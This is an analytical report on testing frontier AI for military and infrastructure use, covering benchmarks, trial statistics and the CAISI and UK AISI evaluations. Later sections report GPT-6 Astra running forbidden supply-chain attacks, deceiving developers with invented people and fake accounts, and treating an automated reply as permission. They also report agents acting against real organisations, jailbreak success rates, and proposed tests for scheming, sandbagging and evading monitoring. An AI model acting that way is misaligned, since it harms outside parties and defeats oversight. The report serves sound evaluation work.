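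The call covers much that ordinary benchmarks leave out. According to the defense journalist Michael Peck, evaluators would compare people working alone, AI working alone and the two working together. A model that scores well alone can still slow a headquarters down if officers have to check everything it writes. The test harness must also simulate failing networks and run automated attacks on the model. Executive Gov, a trade news site, adds that the benchmarks must cover unclassified, secret and top secret work, be hard to game, and set fair baselines using open models.

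The agencies asked vendors for methods of creating benchmarks, so even with a very good harness, someone would still have to write the tasks and decide what counts as a good military plan. Companies had until March 24 to respond, and neither agency appears to have announced a contract since. They may have made an award without publicizing it, which would not be unusual for intelligence work.

In 2025 the Air Force held three experiments, called DASH, to try AI tools in battle management, the work of directing forces during a fight. Osborn (2026), in *Air Force AI Shortens Targeting & Attack*, quotes Colonel John Ohlund, the director of the team behind them, as saying that all the hypotheses proved true, with varying degrees of improvement. According to the article's headline, AI cut the time for targeting and attack from ten minutes to ten seconds. Experiments like these are closer to operational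 testing than a set of questions is. But Ohlund's team also wants to get such tools to the troops quickly, and the time saved does not show how often the recommendations were wrong.

The table sets out what these programs cover. Classified tests may fill some of the gaps.

| Setting | Could a model attack or misuse it? | Can a model be trusted to help with it? |
|---|---|---|
| Computer networks | UK AISI and CAISI cyber tests; NSA benchmark | Mystic Depot, for agencies' own work, if built |
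| Chemistry | DualChem | Not covered |
| Command and intelligence | Partial evidence from cyber tests | DASH experiments; Mystic Depot, if built |
| Power and water | Partial evidence from cyber tests | Not covered |

### How agents break the assumptions of weapons testing

Officials could try to fill the right-hand column with methods they already use to test military equipment. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examined whether those methods suit AI agents that help commanders direct their forces. The Pentagon had launched Agent Network, a project involving such agents, in June 2026. The agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. The department promised rigorous testing.

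The researchers collected 240 testing practices from 26 public documents, mostly American, British and NATO. They worked out what each practice assumes about the system being tested, and also interviewed a dozen experts. They identified eight assumptions and concluded that AI agents weaken all of them.

| What testers assume | What an AI agent does |
|---|---|
| Behavior falls into classes, so one example can stand for many | Composes its own series of steps, so similar tasks can end very differently |
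| Testers know the inputs in advance | Chooses which sources to consult while it works |
| Connections to other systems stay the same | Can gain new tools and helper agents after approval |
| Repeated trials come from one stable process | Carries an early variation into every later step |
| A result holds until someone declares a change | Changes as its memory fills, without any update |
| The objective stays the same | Sets and reorders its own subgoals |
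| Tests of the parts predict the whole | Works from material that other agents write during the task |
| An operator can understand the system and step in | Can act too fast, or produce too much, for close supervision |

The first assumption lets testers of ordinary software group similar inputs and try one from each group, which saves a great deal of work. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that proposes two troop movements. One sends a maintenance unit to another support area. The other moves the unit that shields the main force, an hour before that force goes into action. A tester who groups both as "reassign a unit" and examines only the first would miss a potentially disastrous recommendation.

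Memory causes a different problem. In another of their scenarios, an agent at sea maintains a picture of nearby ships from one watch to the next. It passes on its own guesses along with real observations, and the officer who takes over cannot tell them apart. The guesses also affect what the agent does next. Under normal rules, a new software version would prompt new tests, but here the version has not changed since approval. Clearing the memory would restore the system that testers approved, but the agent would lose the continuity that made it useful.

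Combining AI agents can produce faults that none of them has alone. If separate agents plan supplies, strikes and reconnaissance, each plan may be sound on its own but assume different troop positions. Combining models can also weaken security. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe output 43% of the time by using two models together, although each model complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. The experiment did not involve a military system, but it is a good reason to test agents together.

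Pentagon officials often answer such worries by promising that a person will make the final decision. According to the paper, this is no safeguard if the officer has no time to think. Officers approve more recommendations when a system improves, but also when approving becomes a habit, so a high approval rate could mean either. Testers would need to record when and why officers reject a recommendation.

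### How much confidence current methods justify

Engineers often justify confidence in a system with an assurance case, which consists of a claim, evidence and an argument that connects them. A program office might claim that an agent gives sound advice on moving supplies and offer 500 simulated exercises as evidence. It would also have to argue that those exercises resemble the real operation closely enough. Richard and colleagues consider this argument the weakest part of the case for agents. A program office can run every required test and file every report and still have little reason to think the agent will behave in the field as it did in the tests.

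They conclude that the public record does not support broad claims about how such systems behave. If the methods mature, a program might support the narrower claim that an agent is dependable in one role under stated conditions. Makers of self-driving cars limit their claims this way by specifying the roads, weather and speeds for which they designed a car. A battlefield is much harder to specify, and an enemy will try to create conditions that the testers left out.

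Another narrow claim is that graders can recognize an unsafe plan even when the final answer looks acceptable. To do this, they must check each step, which takes so much labor that testers increasingly use a second model as the judge. These judges are not yet dependable. In research that the paper cites, verdicts changed when testers reworded the instructions without altering their meaning. Changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised false-positive rates by up to 90%. According to the paper, model judges are therefore better suited to exploring and sorting results than to certifying a system.

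Programmers can also write firm rules for the most serious actions and have software check each action against them before the agent carries it out. For example, the software could block an agent from sending an order to a weapons unit without an officer's authorization, whatever the agent's reasoning. This is probably the most dependable measure because it does not require testers to predict the agent's behavior. But it works only for dangers that someone can state precisely, and software cannot enforce a rule such as "Do not misunderstand the commander."

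Finally, testers can run the same task many times and measure how much the results vary. The variation can be large enough to hide real differences. Richard and colleagues cite a finding that the reported effects of seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the normal variation between runs.

Because agents change in use, part of the testing has to continue after deployment. One paper proposes keeping a frozen copy of the approved system and regularly giving it a sample of the live system's inputs. If the two systems' answers diverge, the agent's accumulated memory has probably changed its behavior. The paper also recommends specifying the conditions under which test evidence expires and naming someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

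The study covers only published methods, and the authors acknowledge that classified programs or informal practice may already deal with some of the problems. They inferred most of the difficulties from how agents work and did not test any agent in a headquarters. They call the lack of methods for testing human supervision the largest gap and leave it to later research. The paper gives strong reason to doubt general promises of "rigorous testing", but it does not show that any particular system is unsafe.

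Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, examined public information about four commercial models under Pentagon contract. She argued that they would probably not meet the usual defense thresholds for critical military systems.

### Adapting the Pentagon's test plans

The Pentagon could put these narrower claims in a Test and Evaluation Master Plan, which its weapons programs can already use to set out tests, measures and thresholds in advance. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (Pistillo and Stix, 2025) proposes using these plans for frontier models. The memo comes from Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming (pursuing unintended goals while hiding them) and would benefit if the Pentagon required such tests.

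Under the proposal, testers would first examine a model in a controlled laboratory, looking for sabotage, deliberate underperformance, attempts to disable oversight and secret reporting of confidential data. They would also run "control evaluations", in which a team of people tries to get around the monitoring and access limits that should contain a disloyal model. Only a model that did well enough would move on to operational testing, starting with unclassified information and low-stakes work such as automating documents. If it did something suspicious there, testers could record the situation and simulate thousands of continuations in the laboratory.

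Before testing began, officials would write down the failure rates they were willing to accept, how many tests they would run, and how much time and access the testers would have. The acceptable rate could depend on the circumstances, since a model that deceives its users after testers have told it to pursue a harmful goal is less alarming than one that does so unprompted. Setting the standard first makes it harder to lower later, as Pentagon officials did for weapons that performed poorly before Congress created the independent test office.

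Pistillo and Stix also suggest a way to get access without a new law. In June and July 2025 the Pentagon hired OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI through prototype agreements, contracts whose terms the two sides can negotiate freely. Officials could write the tests into such an agreement as conditions of success and refuse a production contract if the model failed. Pistillo and Stix consider this especially important for models that companies adapt to classified networks. Such models will probably never be sold to the public, so outside researchers would have no chance to find what the Pentagon's testers missed.

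The plan would fit easily into existing procedures, but it covers only part of the problem, because an honest model can still recommend a bad route for a supply convoy. The authors accept that no test can yet confirm that a model is reliable, and that there is no scientific basis for a precise scheming threshold. They compare their tests to a background check, which looks for reasons to reject a candidate. They also say the acceptable failure rate may be zero in uses such as warfighting, although no finite number of tests can show that the rate is zero.

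### How many clean trials officials need

If a system has had no failures in n trials, statisticians can still estimate how high its failure rate might be. If the trials are independent and each has the same chance of failure, p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the 95% upper bound, the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with the results. The true rate may be much lower, but the trials cannot show that it is.

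The last column below applies each bound to an agent that makes 200 recommendations a day.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Failures still possible at 200 recommendations a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 20 a day |
| 300 | 1% | 2 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 every 5 days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every 50 days |

By this standard, a model that answered all 600 DualChem questions correctly could still have a true error rate of one in 200. To rule out a failure rate above 1%, testers need about 300 trials without a failure, or about 473 in total if one trial fails.

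For most military uses, a trial should also be a whole mission rather than a single step. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of a serious error at each step, independently of the others. Over a 200-step mission, it has an 18% chance of making at least one. Testers who count 3,000 correct steps as 3,000 clean trials would therefore know very little about whether the agent can complete a mission.

The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) says in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that live tests of every combat scenario are not feasible, so it relies partly on simulation and wants testers to check the simulations continually against physical results. Three hundred simulated runs without a failure would show that an AI agent probably fails less than 1% of the time in that simulator. How well that figure applies to a real operation depends on the simulator's quality, which the calculation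 does not take into account.

Model updates can make much of the earlier testing unusable. If a developer replaces the model after 300 clean trials, those trials are evidence about the new version only to the extent that testers can show the two behave alike. Otherwise testers have to start again, and after 50 clean trials the bound for the new version is 6%. A department that wanted to stay below 0.1% with a model that changed every month would need 3,000 trials a month, or about 100 a day. The Pentagon wants to deploy new models within 30 days, which would leave little time for trials on that scale.

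An agent with a long memory breaks the rule even without an update, because what it learns in one trial can affect the next. Testers could keep the trials independent by wiping the memory before each one, but they would then be testing an agent without the memory it will have in service.

Similar test cases provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. Suppose testers create 300 trials by writing 30 scenarios and changing minor details to make ten versions of each. If all ten versions of a scenario always succeed or fail together, the testers effectively have 30 trials, and the bound is 10% instead of 1%. If results within a scenario instead have a correlation of 0.5, a standard correction from survey statistics divides the number of trials by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5, or 5.5. That leaves about 55 effective trials and a bound of roughly 5.5%. Adding ten scenarios would therefore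 help far more than adding a hundred variations on the old ones.

Correlated errors are also a risk after deployment. If ten water companies use the same model, an unusual storm could cause the same mistake at all of them at once, whereas faults in unrelated systems would rarely coincide. Richard and colleagues therefore recommend buying from several suppliers, since tests of a single system cannot reveal this danger.

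Adversaries are the most serious difficulty because they do not pick cases at random. Suppose one input in 10,000 makes an agent obey an outsider's instructions. Testers who run 3,000 random trials have a 74% chance of finding no such input. An attacker who finds one can use it every time, which in practice raises the failure rate from 0.01% to nearly 100%. No number of random trials can rule out such an input. Testers need people who look for these inputs, and a limit on what the agent can do if someone takes it over.

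The Army faces this problem with Project Griffin, which is to use agents to read its network sensor data and respond to intruders automatically. An official quoted in *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (Lawrence, 2026) warned that "if the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed". An agent defending a network needs broad access to it, so an intruder who took control of the agent would gain that access.

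### Power, water and other operators

A city water company that wants an agent to adjust its pumps would face most of these difficulties with far less money than the Army. It would need a simulation of its own plant and scenarios with broken sensors, sudden demand and deliberate attacks. Like the designers of Mystic Depot, it would want to know whether its operators do better with the agent than without it. A company with two serious incidents a year would collect only 20 test cases in a decade, but it would need about 300 different ones to rule out a failure rate above 1%. Companies could pool their records, but a file of the worst failures at hundreds of water plants would be very useful to an attacker.

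A 2025 Department of Homeland Security directive calls for reliable AI, as the Pentagon's principles do, but it covers the department's own systems and does not tell a water company how to test a pump controller. Pistillo and Stix point out that Homeland Security and the Energy Department can sign the same kind of flexible agreement as the Pentagon. Either department could use one to require a supplier to test a model intended for utilities before the department paid for more than a prototype.

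The June 2026 executive order mainly helps operators assess their exposure to attack. A utility that gets early access to a covered model as a trusted partner can use it to look for weak points in its own network, but it would learn much less about whether to put the model in charge of a plant.

Regulators of dangerous industries have experience with equipment that changes in service. Richard and colleagues point to aviation and nuclear power as models for a rule that a system must be approved again if its behavior changes, even if its software has not. Such a rule would suit a power grid well, but someone would have to decide how large a change should trigger it. The paper calls this threshold a primary unresolved issue.

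### Why so few mission tests exist

Good mission tests depend on information that its owners cannot easily share. A realistic test of military planning may contain real plans, and one for a power company may show how to cause a blackout. The testers then need security clearances, and the model has to run on a protected network. NIST's isolated testbed could solve part of this problem, but only for unclassified data.

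Few people can write the tasks. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that a test item distinguishes between the best models only if its difficulty is close to the limit of what they can do. As models improve, easier items lose their value, and only exceptional specialists can write harder replacements. Ten thousand ordinary evaluators would mostly produce more easy items. Even fewer people can write a military benchmark, because they must understand operations, know how models fail and hold the right security clearance.

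The paper supports its case with pay data from micro1, a company that recruits professionals to train and evaluate AI. The data cover more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance. On average they earned 15% to 25% more per hour for this work than in their main jobs, and those with the hardest tasks and scarcest credentials earned 35% to 50% more. micro1 has an interest in presenting such people as scarce and valuable. If the figures are right, they are evidence that good evaluators are expensive, but a government that can afford an expert's normal salary could probably pay half as much again.

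The economic part of the argument treats benchmarks as public goods, which many people can use at once and which are hard to reserve for those who pay. In the paper's model, a benchmark's value to society depends on its validity, and its builder receives only a fraction of that value. The builder stops investing when another dollar of spending would bring in less than a dollar of income. If the fraction is one tenth, that next dollar would still produce about ten dollars of benefit, nine of them for everyone else. Esposito and Zhang conclude that private firms will build too few good benchmarks unless governments or industry groups pay for them. They add that the cost of replacing old test items rises faster and faster as models improve.

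This describes water companies well. A shared test of pump controllers would help thousands of them, but none would gain enough to pay for it alone. The argument is weaker for a held-out test, because a builder who keeps the items secret can charge developers or buyers for each result. Scale's business depends on customers who will pay for testing. Still, a small utility might reasonably wait for a larger one to buy the test and then copy its choice of model.

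The argument explains less about the Pentagon, because it is a single very large buyer and would receive most of the benefit of its own military benchmarks. If it has too few, the likelier causes are secrecy, a shortage of qualified staff and its own priorities. Its operational test office wrote in March 2026 that the department needs "significant and sustained investments" in modern test facilities, including for AI. Any testing office has a reason to ask for more investment, but this one had also recently lost about half of its posts. Khlaaf sees the cut as a sign that the department wants to adopt AI faster without the checks it has used since the 1980s. She notes that proper testing normally takes much longer than the four commercial contracts allowed. Mystic Depot suggests that the department was divided, since ten months after the cut another Pentagon office was asking industry to help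 it build the missing tests.

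## What government tests have found

Good tests may be missing for military command and water pumps, but governments have tested frontier models many times in cyber work, software engineering and science. In those fields, CAISI and UK AISI have published enough for outsiders to compare some results with developers' claims. CAISI found two Chinese models weaker than their makers claimed. UK AISI found that an OpenAI model carried out forbidden attacks more often than its predecessor, although OpenAI had reported that the newer model was better at staying within its limits.

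### DeepSeek's claims and CAISI's private tests

On September 30, 2025, CAISI published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that CAISI had built privately with universities and other federal agencies, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, and the gap was widest in software engineering and cyber work. On Cybench, a set of cyber tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 74% and DeepSeek V3.1 scored 40%, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

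CAISI also tested security. When it used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task.

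Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates", and South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2025) noted that the report called Chinese models "adversary AI". Readers had some reason to wonder whether a center with a duty to promote American technology had chosen tests that favored American companies. NIST's announcement did not help them judge, because it compared DeepSeek's results with those of its American rivals but not with DeepSeek's own figures.

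CAISI's next evaluation of DeepSeek, in April 2026, did make that comparison. The company's technical report showed V4 Pro performing about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. Using nine benchmarks, CAISI found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The table compares V4 Pro with Opus 4.6.

| Benchmark | Questions | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
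|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | Public | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience (science) | Public | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Public | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 94% | 96% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | Public | 46% | 32%, partly estimated |
| PortBench (software) | Held out | 60% | 44% |
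| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Semi-private | 63% | 46% |

The two models score about the same on the first six benchmarks, where Opus averages 87% and DeepSeek 88%. Opus leads by 16 and 17 points on the last two, whose questions are not public. PortBench is CAISI's own test, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language and must pass hidden checks. The ARC Prize foundation keeps the ARC-AGI-2 questions mostly secret, though a few outside parties may have seen them.

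DeepSeek may have trained on the public questions, but the table does not prove it. The cyber benchmark is public too, and DeepSeek trailed by 14 points there. The science and mathematics tests are also close to saturation, which could hide a real gap. DeepSeek may be weaker at long tasks with software tools, which PortBench and the cyber benchmark both require. Whatever the cause, DeepSeek's figures could all be accurate and still mislead a buyer about how the model compares with Opus.

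CAISI combined the scores with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. A model with ability θ has a 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)) chance of solving a task with difficulty δ, which is 50% when the two are equal. CAISI then converted the abilities to a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so Opus should solve about 76% of tasks at a difficulty where DeepSeek solves half.

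The eight-month lag is less certain than these figures make it look. The method treats ability as a single quantity, though a model can be excellent at mathematics and mediocre at hacking. CAISI also gave its five subject areas equal weight, and ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract reasoning test it ran on V4 Pro, so that benchmark counted as much as all three mathematics tests combined. It was also the benchmark where DeepSeek trailed Opus the most. With other weights, the lag would probably be shorter. CAISI did commit to its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not have picked them based on those results.

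The evaluation also found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model in price and ability, on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI could compare costs. In 2025, CAISI had found that a comparable American model was 35% cheaper than DeepSeek's best. CAISI would have had little reason to publish the newer result if it only wanted to flatter American companies.

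### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Z.ai, another Chinese developer, released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and said its ability fell between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. It also called the model the strongest open-source one on standard coding benchmarks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) disputes the comparison with Opus but mostly accepts the open-source claim. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable model with published weights at the time, but put its overall ability level with that of GPT-5.2, an American model from December 2025. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, against 61% for Opus 4.8.

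Even the agreement about open models depends on the test. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% on PortBench, slightly above GLM-5.2, but the difference is well within the margin of error. CAISI based its judgment on the whole set of benchmarks, most of which are public.

Developers who get a disappointing result usually ask whether the testers ran the model properly, so CAISI took several precautions. It downloaded the weights to its own cloud servers and ran the compressed version that Z.ai seems to offer customers, with Z.ai's recommended settings. It then reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks to check its setup. For the mathematics tests, it used a prompt from Z.ai, without which the scores were 5% to 10% lower.

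CAISI limited how much work each agent could do, which may have affected the result. It allowed one million "weighted tokens" per task on PortBench and half a million on SWE-bench Verified. Each token the model writes counts in full, each new token it reads counts for 23%, and every token it processes, including text it rereads, adds another 2%. An agent that wrote 300,000 tokens, read 500,000 new ones and processed 25 million in all would use 915,000 weighted tokens, just under the PortBench limit. CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, harness and budget. UK AISI has found that such limits also affect how fast the frontier appears to move, so an estimate of how many months a model lags behind it depends partly on the budget.

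CAISI also did not run the coding benchmarks that Z.ai advertised. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* reports that the company claimed 81.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 62.1 on SWE-bench Pro. Those figures may well be right, but CAISI disputed that good scores on chosen benchmarks justify a general ranking beside Opus. In a test by the security company Semgrep, GLM-5.2 did slightly better than two setups of Anthropic's Claude Code at finding one kind of access flaw, so the ranking can change with a narrow enough task.

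Z.ai had published no benchmark results for cyber abilities, resistance to hijacking or safeguards, but CAISI tested all three. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2, whereas the DeepSeek models of 2025 had done much worse. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working attacks without a stated malicious purpose. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

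In its safeguard comparison, CAISI tested the American models with the extra filters their developers run on their own servers, and the Chinese models without any, as a company hosting them itself would use them. It did not test the versions that Z.ai and DeepSeek run for customers, and it warns that those could behave differently. A department can rely on the comparison if it wants to install GLM-5.2 on its own machines, but would need another test if it wants to buy access from Z.ai.

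In its own cyber tests, UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's cyber abilities matched those of Opus 4.6, which was about four months older. The institutes share research and some tools, so their estimates are not fully independent, but their agreement makes a large error by either one less likely.

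In July 2026 the institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One of their tests, ExploitBench, consists of 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives average scores of 76.2% for the leading American models, 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 24.4% for GLM-5.2. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases and the Chinese models in none. Two weeks earlier CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on the same benchmark, with a margin of 0.9 points, so government testers can get different results when they repeat a test on the same model. The difference is small compared with the gap of more than 40 points between the American and Chinese models, but it would matter to an agency applying a fixed threshold.

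### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

UK AISI tests cyber skills on "ranges", simulated computer networks that a model has to attack from beginning to end. The first, The Last Ones, is a company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The second, Cooling Tower, includes operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. On December 1, 2026, the institute published results from a third and much harder range, Zero Energy. The table shows in how many attempts a model completed the whole attack.

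| Range | Model and month of report | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version, May | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, May | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3, July | 1 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, April | None |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version, May | 3 of 10 |
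| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol, December | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra, December | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra, December | 12 of 12 |

Anthropic had presented Mythos Preview as a major advance in cyber capability, and UK AISI's April test supported that. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated network. It got through 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the institute wrote that it could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. The test therefore left extreme fears about the model untested, although *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, credits the institute with debunking them as well as confirming part of Anthropic's claims.

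The May results, in UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, came from a newer version of the same model. The institute concluded that capability can jump without a new product. The rise from three successes in ten attempts to six is weak evidence for this by itself. If both versions had a long-run success rate of 45%, two series of ten attempts would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The Cooling Tower results are more persuasive, because the earlier version had never completed that range. The earlier version's failure there in April was also little guide to how it would handle industrial equipment, since it got stuck in the ordinary office computers that came first.

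Zero Energy was an attempt to build a test that would last. The institute spent five months on it with help from SpecterOps, an American security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Unlike the earlier ranges, it has no path planted by the designers for the attacker. It has three separate groups of Windows systems, encrypted or signed internal traffic, a special workstation for administrators and automatic protection on each machine. The model had to obtain the administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password) for the research part of the network. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would manage it.

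GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on the first try. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models designed experiments to learn how the protected services worked, and built their own tools to attack them.

This result bears directly on a claim by OpenAI. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company stated that the model could find unknown flaws and new ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. The British test confirms the part about guidance, and it adds one protected network on which the model succeeded every time. It cannot confirm "many", and the network was easier than a well-run company's in several ways:

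- The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards.
- Nobody watched the network or responded to alerts.
- The testers had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- The network was small, had no real users and did not use cloud services, which most organizations now depend on.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

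The last of these changed what the test measured. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes the institute's explanation that the models in effect began from "a position of assumed compromise", although they had no login details. The result is therefore better evidence of what a model can do once it is inside a network than of whether it can get in. The next version of the range will test the two separately.

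OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that it had since released the model with stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Those safeguards are relevant to the risk from ordinary customers, but they do not help if somebody steals the weights or finds a way around them. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, a senior technical official at the NCSC, cautions that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

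After the April test, UK AISI said it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response to incidents. By December it had added automatic protection but not real-time response. The main open question about The Last Ones is still whether a model can beat defenders who fight back, though the models are now much stronger.

### Two opposite findings about GPT-6 Astra

The sharpest disagreement between a developer and a government tester is over how Astra behaves when nobody has told it to attack. OpenAI reported in the system card that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorized scope. OpenAI had replayed more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks in a simulation and counted cases of serious misbehavior. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives totals of 34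 cases for Astra and 73 for Sol.

UK AISI tested Astra before its release and published its findings on September 28, 2026. It gave Astra, Sol and the older GPT-5.5 a security test inside a simulated internet to see whether they would attack software outside the permitted scope. It looked mainly for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that other programs depend on. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra invented people to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It still occasionally completed an attack after the institute rewrote the instructions to state that only certain local systems were in scope.

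Astra looked about half as dangerous as Sol in OpenAI's test but more than four times as dangerous in UK AISI's. Both results can be right, because a model can be safer in one situation and more dangerous in another. OpenAI measured how often something goes wrong in ordinary coding work, and counted fewer than two serious cases per thousand tasks for either model. UK AISI put the models in a situation where an attack would help them reach their goal.

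Part of the difference may also come from skill. The 29.2% counts completed attacks, and Sol may have started some it could not finish. But the institute found that Astra carried out a range of forbidden activities at a higher rate, so skill is unlikely to be the full explanation. Astra often asked for permission first, which the other two models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgment, and it sometimes treated that as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

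UK AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity, so customers should see fewer attacks than the testers did. The institute says the main limitation of its test is that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently. The model might therefore be more careful with real targets, but an earlier evaluation gives some reason to doubt this. In that evaluation, the institute ran one cyber challenge 122 times with access to the live internet, and in ten runs agents took unauthorized action against real people and organizations. Of the 19 actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol.

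The software developer Simon Willison criticized the setup of that evaluation. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and had disabled the classifiers, so he found it "entirely unsurprising" that they attacked real targets. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, has since tightened security, and ran Zero Energy with the internet off. But testers face a dilemma, because a model may recognize a closed simulation as a test, while testing on the live internet gives more realistic results but puts the public at risk.

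OpenAI had qualified its claim before the British report appeared. Its September 9 correction to the system card added that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. An official who read only the original summary would have had a more favorable view of Astra than OpenAI was willing to defend six days later.

### Why developers credit the British institute

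When a tester finds a weakness in an unreleased American model, the developer may mention it in the system card. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, but none that CAISI found. The lack of CAISI findings needs explaining, since CAISI has the advantage of being in the same country as the developers.

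Money is the obvious explanation, as the British institute has several times CAISI's budget. In the Zero Energy project, all 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra together cost about $2,000 at the median price, which even CAISI could afford. The main expense was five months of work by people who know how to build a secure network. CAISI has some of the most respected technical staff in Washington, but far fewer people than its British counterpart.

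Poor access explains less, since American developers do give CAISI special versions of their models. For its report on GLM-5.2, CAISI ran Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 for comparison, using versions without the extra filters found in the public ones. The report also published a few independent results for American models, such as 80% for Mythos Preview and 78% for GPT-5.5 on the held-out PortBench. But CAISI did not remove the safeguards trained into the models, which a search for the most dangerous abilities would require.

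Secrecy may explain much of what is missing from the public record. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly published pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. CAISI's public evaluations since then have covered Chinese models, and in June 2026 White House officials told it to stop publishing assessments. CAISI can also test in classified settings, and a developer could hardly include classified findings in a system card. CAISI may therefore have found serious weaknesses that nobody outside the government and the companies knows about.

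The two institutes also do different work. UK AISI has a "red team" that attacks models' safeguards and the monitoring systems inside the companies. This work finds specific flaws that a developer can repair and then acknowledge. President Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models. Comparing those with American models produces a ranking, which doesn't show an American developer what to fix. A list of credited flaws would therefore favor UK AISI even if both institutes were equally good.

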